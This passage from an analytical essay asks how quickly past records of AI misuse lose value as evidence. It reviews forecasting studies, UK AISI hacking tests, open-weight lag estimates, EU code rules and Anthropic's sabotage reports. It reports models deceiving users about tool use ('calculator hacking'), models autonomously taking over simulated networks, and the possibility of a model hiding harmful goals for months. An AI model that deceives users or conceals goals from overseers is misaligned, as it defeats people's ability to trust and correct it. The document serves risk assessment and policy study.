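Halving is only an example. If a record kept 90% of its weight at each step, the ceiling would be five years. If it kept 10%, the ceiling would be less than seven months, only slightly more than the newest generation's own record.

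A slow rate is reasonable if the new model scores about the same as the old one on relevant tests, has safeguards at least as strong, and is available to the same kinds of people. It is also reasonable if the old record shows little misuse because of defences outside the model. A fast rate is appropriate after a large jump in test scores, a loosening of safeguards or a release of the model's weights. Even a fast rate gives the old record too much weight if the new model has passed a capability threshold that the old one had not reached.

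A record can also go out of date between releases. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that no model, including the earlier version, had finished before. Add-on software has a similar effect. In late 2024, the best software that outside developers had built around models raised average success on a programming test by almost 40%, according to UK AISI. If attackers get better tools for a model they already use, its earlier record comes from a weaker system, even though the model has the same name.

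### Forecasting from the last model's rate

The simplest way to use an old record is to forecast that its rate will continue. OpenAI has tested this forecast, though for a different problem from misuse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied how often the company's models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They compared the simple forecast with a method that reuses the previous model's conversations:

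1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
4. After release, the same checks on real conversations show how accurate the forecast was.

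The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the model's real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

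| Change in the real rate from the previous model | Categories | Simulation more accurate | Previous rate more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 9 |

Overall, simulation did not forecast rates more accurately than assuming they would stay the same. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that it would, but the data did not support that prediction (p = 0.66). This result is the best evidence so far for trusting past records, as many rates changed little from one release to the next.

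Simulation beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed, which is a modest success. The simple forecast was, by definition, wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories, and coin tosses would do as well as simulation about 11% of the time. A developer also can't tell before release which row of the table a category will fall in.

The stronger argument for simulation is that it can predict whether misbehaviour will become more or less common, which the simple forecast never does. Over three releases, it got the direction right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Its estimates of the rates were usually within a factor of two to five.

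One prediction was much further off. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the model's tools worked. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the old conversations were still a good sample of what users would ask, but it was hard to reproduce what the new model would do in practice.

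### Old conversations and new models

The study also bears on whether to judge a record's age by calendar time or by capability distance. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between models, but in the categories that changed most, a new model's release made the bigger difference. OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during deployments, so the drift wasn't due to time alone. Still, a record can go out of date while the model stays the same, and Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

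The researchers also made forecasts from much older conversations in WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' ChatGPT conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had each of three GPT-5 models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers may have differed from ordinary users, so the age of the conversations may not explain the whole gap.

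A factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old. The method works because it keeps the users' messages and replaces the old model's responses with the new model's. People's requests had changed fairly slowly. The model had changed a great deal, but the researchers could measure the new one directly.

Developers could do something similar for misuse by replaying logged attempts against a new model with its safeguards on. They would learn whether attempts that used to fail would now succeed, but the replay would miss requests that nobody made because the old model was too weak to be worth asking.

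One reason not to apply the study's results directly to misuse is that it measured common misbehaviour by models in conversations with ordinary users, not harm by attackers. A grader can see a forbidden reply but not an attack that happens later and somewhere else. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the programming agent Codex, and traffic from outside software that calls the models. Someone running a large automated attack would be more likely to use Codex or outside software than an ordinary chat.

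Williams and colleagues also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance that it would is about 10%). And all the models in the study belonged to one series, so the results are not evidence that the method would still work after "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. Old conversations may contain nothing that would bring out a new ability. The simple forecast has the same two weaknesses, and rare events and sudden changes are what people worry about most in misuse.

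### How fast hacking skill has grown

Applying capability distance to misuse requires regular measurements of a harmful skill, and the best series is for hacking. UK AISI gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it has a given success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

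In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals to calibrate its tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software engineering, a broader skill.

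If a record's weight falls continuously, halving each time the time horizon doubles, then a quiet record counts for at most about 1.44 times the doubling time, however long it is.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Weight of a year-old record | Ceiling on effective exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 43% | 14 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 35% | 12 months |
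| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 23% | 8 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 17% | 7 months |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 14% | 6 months |

The weight of a year-old record varies threefold depending on which estimate is used, but every ceiling is between six and 14 months. The table's assumption that each doubling in task length discounts the record equally is more doubtful than the doubling times. Longer tasks matter for misuse only if they make new attacks possible. If a typical attack takes an expert 20 hours, two doublings from 15 minutes to an hour may change very little, while two doublings from 10 hours to 40 may change almost everything. A fixed rate would discount the record too much in the first case and too little in the second.

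Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, far exceeded the trend, and the institute couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Because no task takes an expert longer than about 12 hours, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

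### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI therefore now relies more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a poorly defended network with a planted 32-step route through it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. Mythos Preview then did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

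UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies counts 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The three models came out between July and November. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

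The time and money needed fell quickly too. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to take over the network, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hacking skill did jump from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but probably less abruptly than it appears from the Zero Energy results alone. Those results went from no successes to all successes on a test where only taking over the whole network counted as success. On Irregular's more varied tests, Astra was clearly better than Sol but still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

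The conditions also favoured the models. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and some of the network's Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to be inaccessible at the start. However, better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results. According to Zorz, the institute did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

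The NCSC responded the same day with its post on a "step change" in AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks. According to KBY Technologies, the agency said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. Some of those analyses were less than a year old. The NCSC also said the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. It thought the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards.

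The NCSC's judgement is close to the lower rows of the table, where a year-old record keeps about a sixth of its weight. But the NCSC was judging risk analyses in general and did not propose a rate at which records lose weight.

### The lag before open-weight models catch up

Most attackers cannot use the strongest closed models freely, because the developers restrict access and block many requests. The capability of open-weight models is therefore more relevant to them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in summer 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

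The estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model that CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking at release. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on few ranges. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on short tasks. It did worse on The Last Ones, but a full run cost about $1.19, against about $85 for Opus 4.5.

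The gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, which means that open-weight models are improving faster. Measured by the midpoint of each range, the gap shrank from about 8 months to about 5.5 over roughly 13 months. In that time, open-weight models made the progress that had taken closed models 15 or 16 months. The record of misuse with open-weight models therefore goes out of date slightly faster than one would estimate from the trend for closed models.

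Defenders can use the lag to prepare, which was the purpose of giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) credits this arrangement with a large rise in the number of serious flaws that companies disclosed and fixed. Its author thought the strongest models had so far mostly helped cybersecurity, probably because access to them was restricted.

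The lag also delays the record. While only vetted users have a capability, an absence of attacks shows mainly that the restrictions are working. Those restrictions no longer prevent misuse once an open-weight model has the same capability, but attackers need time to adopt the model and agencies need time to notice the attacks. If open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up and a rise in attacks takes another two or three months to become public, as it did in Britain in autumn 2026, the first clear evidence arrives 6 to 10 months after the closed model's release. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the best closed models can by then handle tasks about two and a half to four times as long as at release.

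The misuse record therefore always partly reflects capabilities that frontier models have since surpassed. This makes it a poor guide to a new frontier model, but the same lag means that tests of closed models can show, several months ahead, what attackers will be able to do with open ones. The delay can exceed this estimate, as it did in 2026, when attackers also had to wait for a convenient tool.

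Nobody knows whether open-weight models will stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. AISI warned that its estimate did not show how soon open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI similarly considered the latest closed models a break in the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the lag holds, an equivalent open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. The NCSC forecasts that similar capability will probably reach open models during 2027, which allows for a longer delay.

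### Motives and means

Some parts of the misuse record go out of date faster than others. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC considered AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Criminals wanted money and governments wanted secrets long before language models existed, so the record of who attacks, whom they target and what they hope to gain should go out of date slowly.

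The weaknesses that attackers exploit have also changed slowly, so the earlier record was a much better guide to the methods attackers used in autumn 2026 than to the number of attacks.

| Part of the record | Usual rate of ageing | What could make it age faster |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries, and why | Slow | A cheap tool or a well-known success that attracts new people |
| Which weaknesses they exploit | Slow | Models that routinely find new flaws, or defenders who fix the old ones |
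| How well safeguards stop them | Varies with each update | A universal jailbreak, or an open-weight model of similar strength |
| How many attacks they can run | Fast | Lower prices and more automation |
| What the model enables them to do | Fast | A capability threshold |

How much a run of quiet years counts as evidence depends heavily on how fast that evidence goes out of date. Suppose evidence about motives loses half its weight every ten years and evidence about capability loses half every 4.7 months. A five-year record then counts as more than four years of evidence about who wants to cause harm, but less than seven months of evidence about what they could do with a current model.

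The ten-year figure is a guess, and it applies best to groups that already exist. Agencies have watched professional criminals and state hackers for decades, but they know much less about people who would like to cause harm and have never had the skill, since such people rarely appear in any record until a model or a tool makes an attempt worthwhile.

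## How laws and developers carry evidence from one model to the next

Developers release models faster than they can repeat every test, so regulators and companies need rules for when evidence about one model may count for another. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models includes such a rule. Developers of these models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to assess and limit "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

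The code came out on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories.

### The EU's similar-model rules

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer do less for a new model if it resembles an older one that counts as a "safe reference model". An older model can qualify if the developer has fully assessed its risks, found them acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office, or if the model was already on the market when the code came out. In both cases the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

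The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
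3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

A record of little reported misuse is not among these conditions. It matters more for the reference model, especially one released before July 2025, because the lack of known problems can replace a full assessment for such a model. Claude Opus 4 could in principle have qualified as a reference model after seven weeks on the market. The benchmark condition limits the harm this could do, since Opus 4 cannot be the reference for a new model that scores clearly higher, and the most capable models are now far ahead of it.

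Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model, then releases a smaller one and later a successor. The scores here are invented.

| | Reference model | Smaller model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 48% | 31% | 48% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 25% | 10% | 55% |
| Safeguards | Filters and account bans | The same | The same |
| New route to harm | – | None | Can run a whole cyberattack alone |
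| Status for biological risk | Reference | Similarly safe or safer | Similarly safe or safer |
| Status for cyber risk | Reference | Similarly safe or safer | Does not qualify |

The smaller model qualifies on both risks. The successor fails the first two conditions for cyberattacks, so the developer has to assess that risk in full but can still use the comparison for biology. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called this "a pretty broad ranging clause" and gave the example of a developer training the large, medium and small models of one family at the same time, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

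A model's lower scores are not always enough to show that it is as safe as a more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter protections than Claude Opus 4.6, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions in real time. To claim that Haiku is similarly safe, Anthropic would have to show that Haiku's weaker abilities make up for the missing filters.

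### What the status removes

A developer whose model is similarly safe or safer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updates it would otherwise have to give the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models.

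A company that uses the exemption still has to send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. But the exemption removes the outside checks most likely to expose a bad comparison. People outside the company and the AI Office might never see the benchmark scores behind it.

Monitoring after release also carries evidence between models. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as rewarding people who find flaws and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A serious incident or near miss involving one model is a reason to revise the report on any similar model. Evidence of harm therefore carries over easily between older and newer models, in both directions, while evidence of safety carries over only to a model that meets the three conditions. This fits the earlier finding that one harmful event is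 much stronger evidence about a new model than a few months without one.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Models can improve a lot in that time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can handle doubles in less than five months. The developer must still act sooner if it has reason to think that the new model itself poses unacceptable risks.

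### Identical systems and equivalent devices

It is hard to decide how similar two systems must be for the record of one to count as evidence about the other. An older industrial standard, IEC 61508, counts past use only if the system and its use are identical. If regulators applied that rule strictly to AI, almost every misuse record would become unusable within days. A developer who blocked a newly discovered jailbreak, for example, could no longer use the model's earlier record, even though the change had made the model safer.

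American regulators of medical devices are much less strict. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device under a procedure called 510(k) if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most manufacturers can show this without a clinical trial.

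The weakness is that small differences accumulate over a chain of comparisons. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the system began in 1976. If each device fails 10% more often than its predicate, which might look negligible in any one comparison, after twelve steps a device fails about three times as often as the first.

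In one well-known case, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip back through a chain of dozens of earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

The EU code also allows comparison with an earlier product and makes an exception for products sold before the rules existed. It partly guards against long chains of comparisons by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. A developer should therefore not be able to use a newer model that skipped parts of the assessment as the reference for the next one. The wording is somewhat unclear, though, because a model lawfully exempt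 from outside evaluation might still count as fully assessed. Regulators could settle this by requiring developers to compare every later model with the original reference.

### Judging a model by the risk it adds

The chain problem returns when a developer judges a model only by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Earlier releases set the baseline, so each release makes the next one look more acceptable. Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model is 20% more useful to attackers than the best one on the market. Each release adds only 20%, but after ten releases the best model is about six times as useful to attackers as the best one at the start.

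Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that a decision should depend on what it changes. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own protects almost nobody. The EU code applies this reasoning when it lifts the duty to protect a model's parameters from theft if a more capable open-weight model exists, since a thief would gain nothing. The argument is good for a single release but poor for a long series of them, because the companies that use it are also creating the baseline. It also fails if the existing model is available only behind strong safeguards and the new one is not.

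Another reply is to fix the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, does this for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a model could replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if, for example, the best AI models available were those of 2023. A model from 2027 would be compared with the same baseline, however many similar models were on sale by then.

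A company can also report the total risk alongside the added risk. Anthropic's risk reports estimate both the risk its own models add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits and describe what it has done to alert the public. If that small share plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

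These rules make the reasoning visible but do not limit total risk. Anthropic's first policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge every developer's case for safety. Without such a body, each company can correctly say that it adds little risk, even as the total keeps rising.

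### When developers have to test again

Early frameworks tied new tests to computing power. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for testing at every doubling of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 version set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. The company had extended the time limit from three months, which it found left too little time for thorough tests.

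All three have since come to rely more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model and major changes in how people can use it, but includes minor updates and smaller copies only if they turn out unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires an assessment when a frontier model first goes on sale, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither sets a fixed expiry date for test results.

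Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It may assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so the company decides when its old analysis stops applying.

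A report can also be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz said that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long.

A computing threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a model that improves through better methods or tools. A company can use its judgement to account for those improvements, but only if it is willing to conclude that it needs a new assessment. The EU code combines some of both approaches. A developer has to revise its report after material changes in a model's capabilities, tools or use. For its most capable models, it generally has to do so at least every six months, even if no incident occurs. This deadline does not establish that the evidence stays reliable for six months.

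Anthropic set more precise limits in its February 2026 assessment of sabotage, the risk that a model itself acts to cause harm. Because small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour, the company wrote that the assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models". It listed developments that would call the assessment into doubt unless further evidence supported it:

| What the assessment assumed | Example of a change that would undermine it |
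|---|---|
| Someone has audited every widely used model | A newly retrained model goes into broad use |
| The audit methods still work | Reasoning ability improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| No release is a dramatic improvement | One stage of training grows at least fivefold, or the model gains as much as from five times the computing power |
| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can observe it in a risky setting |

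Similar limits would be useful in arguments about misuse. Readers would know in advance when a reassuring argument stops applying, so a company would find it harder to keep using the argument after circumstances change. The first and last rows would need different tests, though, because a developer can't audit its users the way it audits a model.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic has also used the lack of trouble from earlier models as evidence about a new one, though this evidence concerned sabotage rather than misuse. Its approach changed between 2025 and 2026.

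Anthropic (2025) left most post-release evidence out of its first sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4, because it wanted an argument that could also apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks. Those models would not yet have a record of their own. Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR (2025), an outside reviewer of the report, noted that Anthropic applied its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope.

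Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again used the record of earlier models as evidence. Anthropic wrote that its earlier frontier models had "been deployed widely enough, including in relatively high-stakes use cases" that if any had consistently pursued harmful goals, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs". It had seen no such signs. Because Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in training and capability, Anthropic considered it very unlikely to have such goals either.

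Anthropic wrote that "this is not a fully general form of argument" and that it could not show that all future models would be safe. The argument needs an earlier model that was trained in a similar way and was not dramatically less capable. That model must also have shown no significant early warning signs while people had good visibility into its use and researchers were actively looking for trouble. Anthropic said the argument could still fail if someone tampered with the new model's training data, or if a model hid its goals so well that it did nothing suspicious for months.

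Anthropic relied partly on the record, but it also tested Opus 4.6 for harmful goals and examined whether the model could have hidden them.

METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed that too. The review assessed the report as a whole and did not confirm that a record with few reported incidents is reliable.

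The argument is weaker for misuse than for sabotage. Two models trained in similar ways may well have similar goals, but a small gain in a model's skill can get an attacker past a bottleneck even if the model is otherwise unchanged. The absence of warning signs is also easier to interpret for sabotage, because Anthropic's models do a lot of work inside the company, where staff can watch them. A person planning an attack may use several services or do the important part offline.

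The report's conditions are still a good test for citing a misuse record. OpenAI met some of them with GPT-2, because the previous version was similar and the company had been looking for misuse. But it could see little of what the most skilled attackers were doing.

### Old results in a new model's assessment

Developers reuse test results as well as deployment records. In February's *Risk Report*, the table for Opus 4.6 lists the 2.53-fold result from Opus 4's bioweapon planning trial. Anthropic had not repeated the trial because it now applies the stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. It saves this expensive test for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

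This use of old evidence is sensible because it can only lead to more protection. Opus 4 was already capable enough to justify the safeguards, and a stronger model would hardly justify weaker ones. But the old result doesn't measure how much Opus 4.6 helps an attacker. Anyone who used 2.53 to calculate the remaining risk would be assuming that uplift had stayed the same for nine months.

Anthropic wrote that chemical and biological attacks had so far been rare, with limited casualties, but that the possible damage still called for action. It added that such an attack might come with no early warning signs, which is a reason to expect few recorded incidents whether or not the danger is growing.

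Anthropic's main evidence about its safeguards comes from deliberate attempts to break them. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part in a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Contractors also search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access. Anthropic has given less priority to analysing stored conversations after the fact. It had hoped this analysis would show how often people use jailbreaks in practice, but said the results had not been useful enough to act on. Paid hacking can test how hard a safeguard is to break but can't show how many real attackers are trying.

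The August 2026 report revealed a more basic problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left contractors' conversations without these filters from May 2025 until April 2026, a period that included February's assessment. A record of safeguards is useful only if the developer knows where they were switched on. Even if none of those conversations led to harm, they would be weak evidence about the public, because contractors are not typical of people who might want a weapon.

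The same report raised Anthropic's published estimate of the risk from models acting against human intentions in high-stakes settings. The estimate went from very low to low within six months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

Evidence of misuse also reaches these assessments late. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the models involved. Fable 5, its first model of the stronger Mythos class on general sale, was available for less than three months of that period. Its absence from the list is weak evidence that attackers cannot misuse it, because they had little time to try and Anthropic had even less time to catch them.
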